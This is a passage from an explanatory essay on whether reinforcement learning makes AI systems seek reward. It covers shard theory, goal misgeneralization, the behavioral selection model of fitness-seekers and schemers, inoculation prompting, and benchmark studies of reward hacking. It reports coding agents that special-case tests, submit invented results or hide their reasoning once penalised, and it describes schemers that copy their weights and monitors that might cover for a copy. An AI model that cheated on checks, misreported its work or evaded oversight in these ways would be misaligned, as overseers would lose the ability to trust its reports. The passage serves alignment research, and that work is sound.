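The probability of each plan is then proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the robot can either fetch a diamond or play a video game. When the diamond is in full view, the diamond shard adds 3 to the score for fetching it, and a game shard adds 2 to the score for playing. The robot fetches the diamond about 73% of the time. If the diamond is behind a door and the diamond shard is only a third as active, it adds only 1, and the robot fetches the diamond about 27% of the time with no change in its training.

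Early shards also affect what the robot learns later. A robot that likes diamonds goes to them and earns its next rewards there, so training strengthens the diamond shard again. Another concept might have worked as well, but training doesn't strengthen it if the robot never acts on it. In the story, this keeps the concept of a diamond from being replaced by more exotic ones the robot could form as it gets smarter, but it would protect a bad early habit in the same way.

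The grown robot mainly wants diamonds, but it also has shards for power, games, human approval and reward. The reward shard is weak and may come from a stage in which the makers offered gambles, such as a choice between two certain diamonds with negative reward and an even chance of five with positive reward. They meant to teach the robot to want more diamonds, but this could also have taught it to care about reward. So some desire for reward appears even in a story that Turner wrote to show how training could instil a different aim. The robot also kills everyone so that it can make diamonds undisturbed. Turner allows this outcome because he only wanted to know whether simple training could produce a chosen value.

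Shard theory is hard to test in this form. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which is sympathetic to the theory, says that nobody can quantify the theory's concepts, so it is difficult to prove any particular explanation wrong. The scores above are only an illustration, and researchers have no agreed way to find a shard in a network and measure its bid. Turner leaves the question of whether the theory is right to interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks.

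### The agent that ran past the coin

In an early test of whether agents come to aim at what they get reward for, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a small agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

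The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

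Credit assignment suggests why. In a simple model of the agent, the log-odds of stepping right are the sum of two weights. One weight counts on every step, and the other counts only when a coin is in view ahead. After a successful run, each step to the right raises every weight that counted on that step by η × A × (1 − p), where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and p is the probability of stepping right. Suppose p starts at one half, A is 1, and the agent takes 50 steps, all to the right, with the coin in view for the last ten. This run adds 25η to the general weight and only 5η to the coin weight. As the agent gets better at running right, 1 − p shrinks towards zero, so later runs add little to the coin weight. The real network is far more complicated, but it also had a simple behaviour available that worked on every training level.

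Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was heading for by giving some levels an end wall it could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran straight through it every time. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So even the critic's reward predictions were tied to the wall, and the agent did not stay where they were highest.

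When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Supporters of the target view can point to these results, because training taught the agent to pursue the rewarded outcome when running right sometimes missed the reward.

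The CoinRun experiments refute the idea that an agent must want whatever its reward function rewards, but they don't show what a planner would want, because the agent may not plan. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned search, and a habit of moving right would explain most of the results. The agent also sees only a picture of the level, and it has no concept of reward that training could have connected to its choices. That it didn't seek reward is therefore little evidence of what a language model that has read about graders would do.

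### A network with two pulls

The same team had trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters, and their work gives a closer look at what a shard might be. Turner supervised the project, published as *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

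The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. Seeing cheese nearby seemed to activate the pull towards it, much as shard theory would predict.

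The researchers then looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, 11 of 128 channels had activity that marked where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

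The researchers could also redirect the network by editing its activations. That layer has 32,768 activations, each linked to a location in the maze. Setting just one to a high value often sent the network to the matching location instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests the network had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

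In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit strengthened the pull towards the corner, and the two edits together had both effects. The pulls therefore seem to be at least partly separate. But adding the cheese difference did nothing, and subtracting the corner edit did not weaken the pull towards the corner.

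This is the most direct evidence for shard-like influences in a trained network. The network has two learned influences on its behavior, one of which depends on context, and neither is aimed at reward as such. But like the CoinRun agent, it has no information about reward, and the edits don't show that it compares routes before it moves. A language model could have several context-dependent influences like these, and one of them could still be aimed at reward.

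EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports some signs that what language models learn stays tied to its context. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one coding problem to another. In experiments that trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily. If habits stay local in one family and spread in another, the form of the update rule alone doesn't determine how narrow a model's habits will be. A general habit of cheating on code would also spread, so spreading doesn't prove that a model seeks reward.

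### Whether the shards survive reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the diamond story, arguing that training a robot around diamonds would never make it very intelligent. Its makers would have to add tasks that require thought, and those tasks would reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the robot to pick up goals that resemble the intended one, such as seeking glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or closeness to a diamond.

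Turner replied that his robot does have to think, because it learns to solve mazes and win at chess. He didn't mind if it came to value understanding as well as diamonds. He agreed that it might learn the wrong concept, which was one of his main worries, but he expected simple measures to prevent this. He also asked why the robot would want glittering things instead of diamonds, when it could want both.

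They disagreed more deeply about what happens when the robot starts to think about its own values. Soares used human conflicts to show how sensitive this process could be. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this might decide to care as much about distant strangers as about people nearby, or to care less about people nearby, and the strength of each feeling at the time doesn't determine which will last.

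Turner answered that a robot that mostly decides by counting diamonds will also judge changes to its values that way, and will reject a change if it predicts the change would lead to fewer diamonds. He thought this argument was strong but needed more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. The argument also assumes that the diamond shard is active while the robot is reflecting. A shard that responds mainly to diamonds in view might have little influence then, while shards tied to planning or gaining power would have a lot. Turner accepts that a shard probably has to be active during reflection to last.

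Soares expected the robot's final goals to be built from fragments that had accompanied reward in training. He doubted that diamonds would be among them, and he didn't think the robot would end up wanting reward. His criticism casts doubt on Turner's hope that developers can choose what an AI values, but it gives much less support to the strong claim that planning comes to aim at the reward signal.

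Reflection could also replace goals tied to particular contexts with a single goal that applies everywhere. In Turner's story, the robot notices that its shards get in each other's way. For example, it may stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred distant ones. Its shards would all do better under a common plan, so they bargain, and the robot adopts a single goal. Turner expects many agents made of shards to end up like this. Some readers thought the theory didn't explain enough about how simple rules about nearby diamonds turn into parties that can negotiate.

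A merged goal need not be reward, but it could spread a weak desire for reward to new situations. Before the bargain, the reward shard was active only where reward had been easy to get. If the bargain gives diamonds a weight of 0.9 and reward a weight of 0.1, the robot would then give up one diamond for ten units of reward in any situation. Stronger shards could instead get rid of the reward shard before any bargain, as people sometimes break habits they dislike. Shard theory doesn't predict which will happen. In a language model, an interest in its grader, learned on graded tasks, would carry over to ordinary use in the first case but not in the second.

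### Models that already know about reward

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, disputed how widely Turner's argument applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agrees that some systems are exceptions, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as choosing whatever action it predicts will bring the most reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a separate model of the environment. Most language models still fall within that limit, but unlike the agents he had in mind, they know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

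In 2022 Turner considered why a robot early in training wouldn't think "If I put this trash away, I will get reward" and have the reward strengthen that thought. He compared this to a robot in a blue room thinking that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and neither thought seemed likely to occur. But a pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and reward, and very little that connects finished tasks with blue walls. Turner noted in the essay that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining would change.

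In December 2025 he withdrew this part of his case. He had argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to pursue it early in training, but that it would not yet know what reward was. He now accepts that a language model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen them. The diamond story has the same weakness, because it depends on the diamond shard forming while the robot knows nothing about its training and so has no concept of a grader for training to strengthen instead.

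That makes Cotra's point about mistaken graders harder to answer. Turner said that an occasional mistaken reward would only weakly reinforce some incidental habit, such as turning round near a wall. This is plausible for a robot that cannot represent its makers' judgement, but less plausible for a language model that can.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for two other reasons. Pretraining text contains many stories about clever AIs that want reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may imitate them. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward on purpose. Developers could tell it to, or they could generate its answers under that instruction and then train it on those answers with the instruction removed. In both cases, reward would become a goal through imitation or deliberate instruction rather than through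 the ordinary reinforcement of successful work.

He stands by his claims about what reward does and what reward functions mean. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer, and he regards cheating by coding agents as a different phenomenon. Højmark and colleagues, who introduce their work with the CoinRun agent, have since run a test that was not possible with that agent, by changing what language models believe about their graders.

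Once a model can think about its grader, the reinforcement view no longer rules out reward-seeking, and much depends on how often such thoughts occur and whether they raise reward. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 5% of its attempts. If those attempts earn an average reward of 0.5, the same as the rest, the one-parameter formula gives an expected change of zero, so the thoughts become no more common on average even if they precede reward hundreds of times. They are expected to become more common only if they earn more reward than the model's other ways of thinking.

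## Whether training selects one goal among the many that earn reward

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues its grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended goal act identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so reward can't favour either one there. Some researchers build on this to take a position between the target view and the reinforcement view. They accept that training strongly favours behaviour that earns reward, but because many motives can produce that behaviour, they look for other influences that would explain which motives a trained model ends up with.

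### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris set out this position in December 2025. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as the joint product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect what it does. A pattern can be a narrow reflex or something as general as a desire for reward. Its influence is the difference it makes to the AI's actions. Researchers could in principle measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how far the probabilities of different actions shift:

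influence in a context = KL(actions without the pattern ‖ actions with it)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a model special-cases a test 10% of the time, but only 1% of the time once researchers disable a certain pattern. The pattern's influence in that context is the KL divergence, 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.1) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9), or about 0.07. If disabling the pattern changed nothing, its influence would be zero.

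Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. Mallen and Shlegeris predict which patterns it will select by using their causal graph, which runs from the agent's work through the tests, the score and the update to deployment. They place a motive on the graph and ask whether an AI that pursued it competently would keep that motive influential into deployment. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and knows it can make them only if developers deploy it, will try to score well. We can predict this without working out each of its actions.

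Three families of motives can earn the maximum reward on this graph, or close to it:

| Family | What it aims at | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Being selected, or a close cause of being selected, such as reward | Continues to do whatever it thinks training would reinforce |
| Schemers | Something that being selected would help to bring about, such as the distant paperclips | Tries to gain long-term power |
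| Kludges | Many narrower things, which together earn high reward | Depends on the mixture, and may closely resemble behaviour in training |

A kludge can include motives that affect behaviour only occasionally. For instance, an agent may always want to pass faulty tests, but this matters only when a test is faulty. Other motives may be active only in some contexts, like the shards of shard theory. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one motive for each could be enough to earn full reward.

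The motives that developers intended are usually not among the best-scoring ones, because they earn less reward whenever the grader is wrong. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to always select the best-scoring motive. They compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on what was likely beforehand as well as on the evidence. Many current models probably don't learn some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning.

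Developers also select among models by testing them and discarding the ones they dislike. Tests that credibly offer reward for harmful behaviour would expose a pure reward-seeker. Schemers would be harder to catch because they want developers to deploy them. But a schemer may give up reward to pursue power by another route, such as copying its weights to an outside computer, or it may mistake a test for a real opportunity.

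### Other goals close to reward

The usual argument for expecting reward-seeking is that wanting reward is a simple goal that works throughout training, and that a model with this goal doesn't have to work out what reward is useful for. In January 2026, Mallen argued in a post for Redwood Research that other fitness-seeking goals have the same advantages, so if reward-seekers are plausible, models with these goals are too.

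One alternative goal is to maximize only the return on the current action. The return is a discounted sum of rewards, and it determines how strongly basic policy-gradient training reinforces the action. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.5 now or 0.6 ten steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The later reward adds only 0.95¹⁰ × 0.6, or about 0.36, to the return, so an agent with this goal takes the 0.5, while an agent that cares about the total reward for the episode waits for the 0.6.

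Return causes reinforcement more directly than total reward does, so training would favour an agent that pursues return wherever the two goals conflict. They can conflict by accident. For example, some algorithms, including PPO, limit how much a single action can be reinforced, which can give different actions in an episode slightly different incentives. Mallen thinks a model is less likely to pursue return if each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because it then has little computation to spend on each action.

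Another possible goal is influence in the deployed model, regardless of reward. Developers might accidentally produce a model with this goal if they detect a reward-seeker with honest tests and then train the behaviour away. The resulting model may care about surviving their tests, or it may still seek reward but have learned not to believe the developers.

A reward-seeker and an influence-seeker would pose different risks. If developers use a reward-seeker to monitor a copy of itself, it has little reason to hide the copy's misconduct, since doing so could reduce its own reward. An influence-seeker in the same role might stay silent because it expects developers to withdraw both models if it reports the misconduct.

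Mallen's argument weakens the strong claim that planning comes to aim at the reward signal, because the reasons given for that claim support several other goals equally well. It weakens the broad target view less, since all these goals are close to reward in the causal chain. Mallen thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

These motives are also difficult to tell apart in practice. The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concerns OpenAI's o3 at the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities. Many people who saw the model's reasoning concluded that it was simply seeking reward on the episode, but one of the researchers who had studied it answered, "we can't tell what it is".

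### What might break the tie

If several motives earn the same reward, training might favour the simpler ones. A single goal that applies everywhere may need fewer parameters than a separate motive for each context, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Some researchers add that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to score well, so there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers. Critics answer that the number of possible goals means little unless we also know how likely training is to find each one.

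The need for extra reasoning, however, favors habits, which work without figuring out what earns reward. A schemer has to reason the most, since it also has to consider whether reward still serves its long-term goal. If training never includes a case where it doesn't, the schemer could lose the tendency to check and come to want reward for its own sake. A fitness-seeker can reason less by relying on habits most of the time and thinking about reward only when those habits seem likely to fail.

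A simple calculation shows how the variety of training environments affects which goal training selects. Suppose each kind of environment has a habit that earns full reward there and takes 200 updates from that environment to learn. Learning to track the grader takes 5,000 updates, which can come from any environment. Tracking the grader also lowers reward by 0.02 per task, because the model spends effort on it and sometimes guesses wrong. If training divides its updates evenly among N kinds of environment, learning all the habits takes 200 × N updates.

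With 10 kinds of environment, the model learns the habits after 2,000 updates, so it never needs grader-tracking. With 100 kinds, it learns grader-tracking after 5,000 updates, when it has had only 50 of the 200 updates it needs to learn each habit. Grader-tracking then earns more reward than the partly learned habits, so training strengthens it. The habits could still replace grader-tracking eventually, since they would earn 0.02 more per task once fully learned. But learning them would take at least 20,000 updates in total, and the model would be using them less and less.

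The count assumes that what the model learns about tracking one grader carries over completely to the others. If only a fraction q carries over, grader-tracking develops first when

1 + q × (N − 1) > 5,000 / 200 = 25

| Share that carries over to other environments | Kinds of environment needed for grader-tracking to come first |
|---|---|
| All | More than 25 |
| One tenth | More than 241 |
| One hundredth | More than 2,401 |
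| None | No number is enough |

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn high reward without it. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that the result depends on learning carrying over between environments. It also suggests that some motives may be easier to get better at. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may discover good strategies sooner, even if it reasons about reward badly at first.

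The evidence so far suggests that strategies learned in one task carry over only partly to others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models which learned to exploit flaws in their training environments could transfer these exploits to other tasks, but only in "structured but limited ways". EleutherAI's experiments also suggest that how much carries over differs between model families. In any case, the counting argument favours any general goal, including a wish to do what users want.

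The order in which a model learns things can also affect which goal training selects. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that tries a crude hack early in training and gets a penalty. The model then stops trying such hacks, so it never discovers a subtler one that would have earned more reward than honest work.

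The behavioral selection model handles such cases badly, because each update depends on the effects of earlier ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such cases directly. They trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They emphasise the role of salient features, which suggests that what stands out to an agent can matter as well as what earns reward.

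Pretraining determines where all this starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to illustrate how the starting point affects the result, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A small example shows how these can arise. Suppose a model acts on a wish to help the user in 30% of attempts and on a wish for reward in 10%. Both always earn a reward of 1. The other 60% of attempts have neither motive and earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.4. If each of the three has its own adjustable score, one average update changes a score by

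η × (how often the model acts that way) × (its reward − average reward)

The score for helpfulness rises by 0.18η and the score for reward-seeking by 0.06η. If training continues in small steps until only 1% of attempts fail, the model acts on helpfulness about 95% of the time and on reward-seeking about 4% of the time. Reward-seeking becomes rarer even though it always earns full reward, because helpfulness was more common and grew faster. Other update rules would keep the original ratio of three to one, so reward-seeking still wouldn't catch up. It would need an advantage to overtake helpfulness, such as extra reward from a mistaken grader.

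### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

If these arguments are right, developers could change what a model learns without changing which answers earn reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, recommends distinguishing training that targets a model's actions from training that targets its motives, and warns that the effects on motives are still hard to predict. Developers use inoculation prompting to try to influence motives. In the training prompt, they tell the model that a bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. They remove this instruction when they use the model.

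If a test is faulty and no instruction permits special-casing it, an obedient agent writes correct code and gets no reward, while an agent that special-cases the test gets a reward of 1. If an instruction permits special-casing, both agents can do it and get 1. Obedience then no longer reduces reward, so training puts less pressure on the agent to abandon it.

Researchers at Anthropic have used this method, called inoculation prompting, in the reinforcement learning of production models. It substantially reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other ways (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025, described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Permission to hack therefore changed what the models learned along with hacking.

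Betley and colleagues made a more exact comparison by training models on two sets of insecure code examples. In the first set, users asked for ordinary code and got code with security flaws. In the second, the answers were the same, but users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on the first set became broadly misaligned, and gave dangerous medical advice or praised Nazis. Models trained on the second set did not become broadly misaligned on the same tests.

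These results fit the reinforcement view well. The answers were identical, but the models generalised differently, presumably because training strengthened different reasons for giving those answers. Knowing which behaviour was rewarded would not have been enough to predict what the models learned.

A defender of the target view can reply that inoculation prompting removes the pressure that was supposed to produce reward-seeking. On that view, reward-seeking should spread where other motives lose reward, and in these experiments obedience still earned reward. Redwood Research likewise lists inoculation prompting among the reasons fitness-seekers may not arise. A reward-seeker might also pass tests for emergent misalignment, because it would expect a grader to prefer harmless answers. The tests therefore measure how far bad behaviour has spread, but they can't show whether a model plans for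 reward.

### A model that learned to cheat from honest answers

If training strengthens the reasons behind an answer, it might teach a model to cheat even when every answer it rewards is honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) report such a case in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking, and removed every solution that special-cased a test. They then trained the model on the remaining solutions and its reasoning for them, without that prompt. The model became more likely to hack, even on the kind of problems it was trained on.

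The training set had 146 examples, so Azarbal could check many of them by hand. She found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic judge had missed. According to a later analysis in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed in 20% that one of the tests was wrong. In these examples the model thought about the tests and still wrote a proper solution. Training may have made this kind of thinking more common, and on other attempts such thinking led to a hack.

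This strongly supports the idea that training affects more than the outcome a grader can check, because a grader that checked only the code would have given all 146 solutions full marks. But the hack-encouraging prompt introduced the interest in tests, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop that interest by itself. The training also had the model imitate a fixed set of solutions. If it had continued as reinforcement learning with an accurate grader, the new hacks would have scored badly and training would have started to remove them. A defender of the target view can therefore regard the effect as temporary, at least where graders can detect a hack.

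Developers can use the same kind of mismatch to improve a model's behaviour. In recontextualization, as Azarbal describes it, they generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforce those answers under a more permissive one. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether the models that seemed to have escaped emergent misalignment had really done so. They asked their models the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly, and then asked them again with some reminder of the training data. Some models misbehaved only when the reminder was there:

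| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% when asked how to make a quick buck | 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when told to fill in a code template |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% with the same template |
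| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing a class |

The last row means that the educational examples were not as harmless as they seemed. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the educational prompt.

Inoculation prompts could act as cues too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without an inoculation prompt gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 answers. Other models were trained with a prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay. Most of these almost never gave their name as Hitler unless a system prompt triggered it, but they did so nearly every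 time when the training instruction was restored. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

A model that had worked out what the instruction asked for would not have responded this way. The wording itself seems to have triggered the behaviour, as a cue triggers a shard or a habit. Defenders of the target view could reply that the models use such cues to guess which grader will score them. That might explain some differences between coding and chat, but no grader in the experiment rewarded doing the opposite of an instruction.

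Their better reply is that Dubiński and colleagues trained these models on fixed examples, mostly written by other models, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. To test whether this mattered, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the training answers came from another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time under the same prompt. When they were GPT-4.1's own, the rate fell to 11.6%, and harmless prompts with similar wording no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped considerably with DeepSeek-V3.1, but it didn't help with Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

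Reinforcement learning may therefore produce fewer accidental associations than these experiments did. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in a model trained by reinforcement learning, and it remained in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

### Measuring which traits training favours

Arguments about which motives training favours would be easier to settle if researchers could measure the selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapted an equation from evolutionary biology for this purpose. A trait can be any property of a model's answers that researchers can score, such as whether the written reasoning mentions a grader. If T is its average level, one update changes it by

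ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

where s is an answer's trait score and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. In the other term, E stands for an average, and Δs is the change in the score of the same answer. This term is zero for traits that are visible in the text, because a given text always gets the same score. It can matter for traits in a model's activations, since the model may process the same text differently after an update.

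For example, suppose 10% of answers mention the grader and an update makes each of them 6% more likely, so that ω is 1.06 for those answers. The average of ω over all answers is always 1, so the covariance is 0.1 × 1.06 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.006, and the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 10% to 10.6%.

A trait can spread through training without causing the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an answer. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor answers became rarer, an effect they call hitchhiking. Thoughts about a grader could spread in the same way if they usually appeared in long, careful reasoning and the care earned the reward.

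Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and between 10% and 90% of the hints were right, depending on the training run. The model got reward only for correct answers, but following the hints would often earn it if most of them were right. To measure how much the model had come to rely on hints, they gave it wrong hints and checked whether it chose a wrong option more often when the hint named that option than when the hint named a different wrong one. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes in reliance they measured.

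The equation holds for any change in probabilities, so this match mainly shows that researchers can estimate the covariance well from samples. It doesn't explain why a trait went along with high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) addresses this question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the source of a misaligned trait and correct it there. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Shlegeris, worked on the paper and verified the framework in experiments on different models and training pipelines. Such measurements could show whether reasoning about graders spreads because it earns extra reward or because it accompanies something else that does.

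## Whether coding agents that cheat are pursuing reward

Coding agents provide much of the evidence about models' motives, because they cheat often enough to study and many write out their reasoning before acting. Most of the recorded cheating comes from tests of finished models, where a high score does not change the model. An agent that cheats in such a test is acting on something it learned earlier, or it mistakes the test for training. In training, finished work leads to passed tests, then a high score, then an update to the model, and researchers can still ask which of these the agent was pursuing.

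### Cheating against instructions

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that recent models were reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's figures for several wordings of a prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
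| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to engage in reward hacking | 70% |
| An explanation that the result would help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

These figures count against the idea that the agent cheated only because it misunderstood what the user wanted. What the agent was pursuing is harder to tell from them. An agent that wanted a high score would ignore the request if it believed that only the measured result counted, but an agent that cheated out of habit would also ignore it if nothing in training had connected the request to the habit.

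Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models during training, where a successful hack does earn reward. In the excerpts that Rogero quotes, one model observes that the tests check only what the main program returns, and then writes "Let's hack." Another considers making a verification function always report success. This is planning in the full sense, because the models choose actions for their expected effect on the tests. The models don't mention a score or an update in any of the excerpts. The excerpts support the weak claim, that planning comes to aim at the rewarded outcome. Turner could accept this evidence too, since reward would have strengthened reasoning about tests whenever that reasoning led to a pass.

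The same research found that when developers penalise a model for thoughts like these, it may stop writing them down and carry on hacking. This limits what developers can learn from its written reasoning.

### Shortcuts when honest work is hard

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution. The tasks also had ordinary weaknesses that a model could exploit, such as grading scripts in the same workspace as the agent's files, and the prompt didn't mention evaluation or oversight. A program searched the logs of the runs for six kinds of exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, while OpenAI's o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%.

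Agents in these runs cheated at different points in the chain. In one run, o3 had to pick certain records out of a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file of precomputed answers, not mentioned in the task, and copied them. The answers were right, so an agent that cared only about finishing the work might also have copied them.

In another run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model and measure its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script would not open the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. An agent whose goal was a working model would not do that. Because R1-Zero based its action on a belief about the grader, the episode also fits the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use. But its goal could have been either a passing submission or something that passing would bring. In its reasoning, R1-Zero described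 the choice as putting "a valid submission" first when time was short.

A third example falls between the tests and the score. An agent considered changing the number of iterations in a speed test to make the reported improvement larger, although the code was hardly any faster. When models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of the exploits, and Thaman thinks this means that models often see exploits as legitimate ways to solve a problem. An agent that thinks this way could be sincerely trying to do the task and still have gotten its idea of the task from graders.

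Reinforcement learning seems to contribute to cheating. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training mainly used examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a gap in all four families of tasks. Because all of their training after pretraining differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In any case, both views predict that rewarding a model on tasks it can exploit will make it exploit more. The two Claude models also went through reinforcement learning, as part of their training, and still cheated in 0% of runs.

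Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new ways to cheat. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the Claude models could be chance if taken individually, but all 13 models cheated more on the harder versions.

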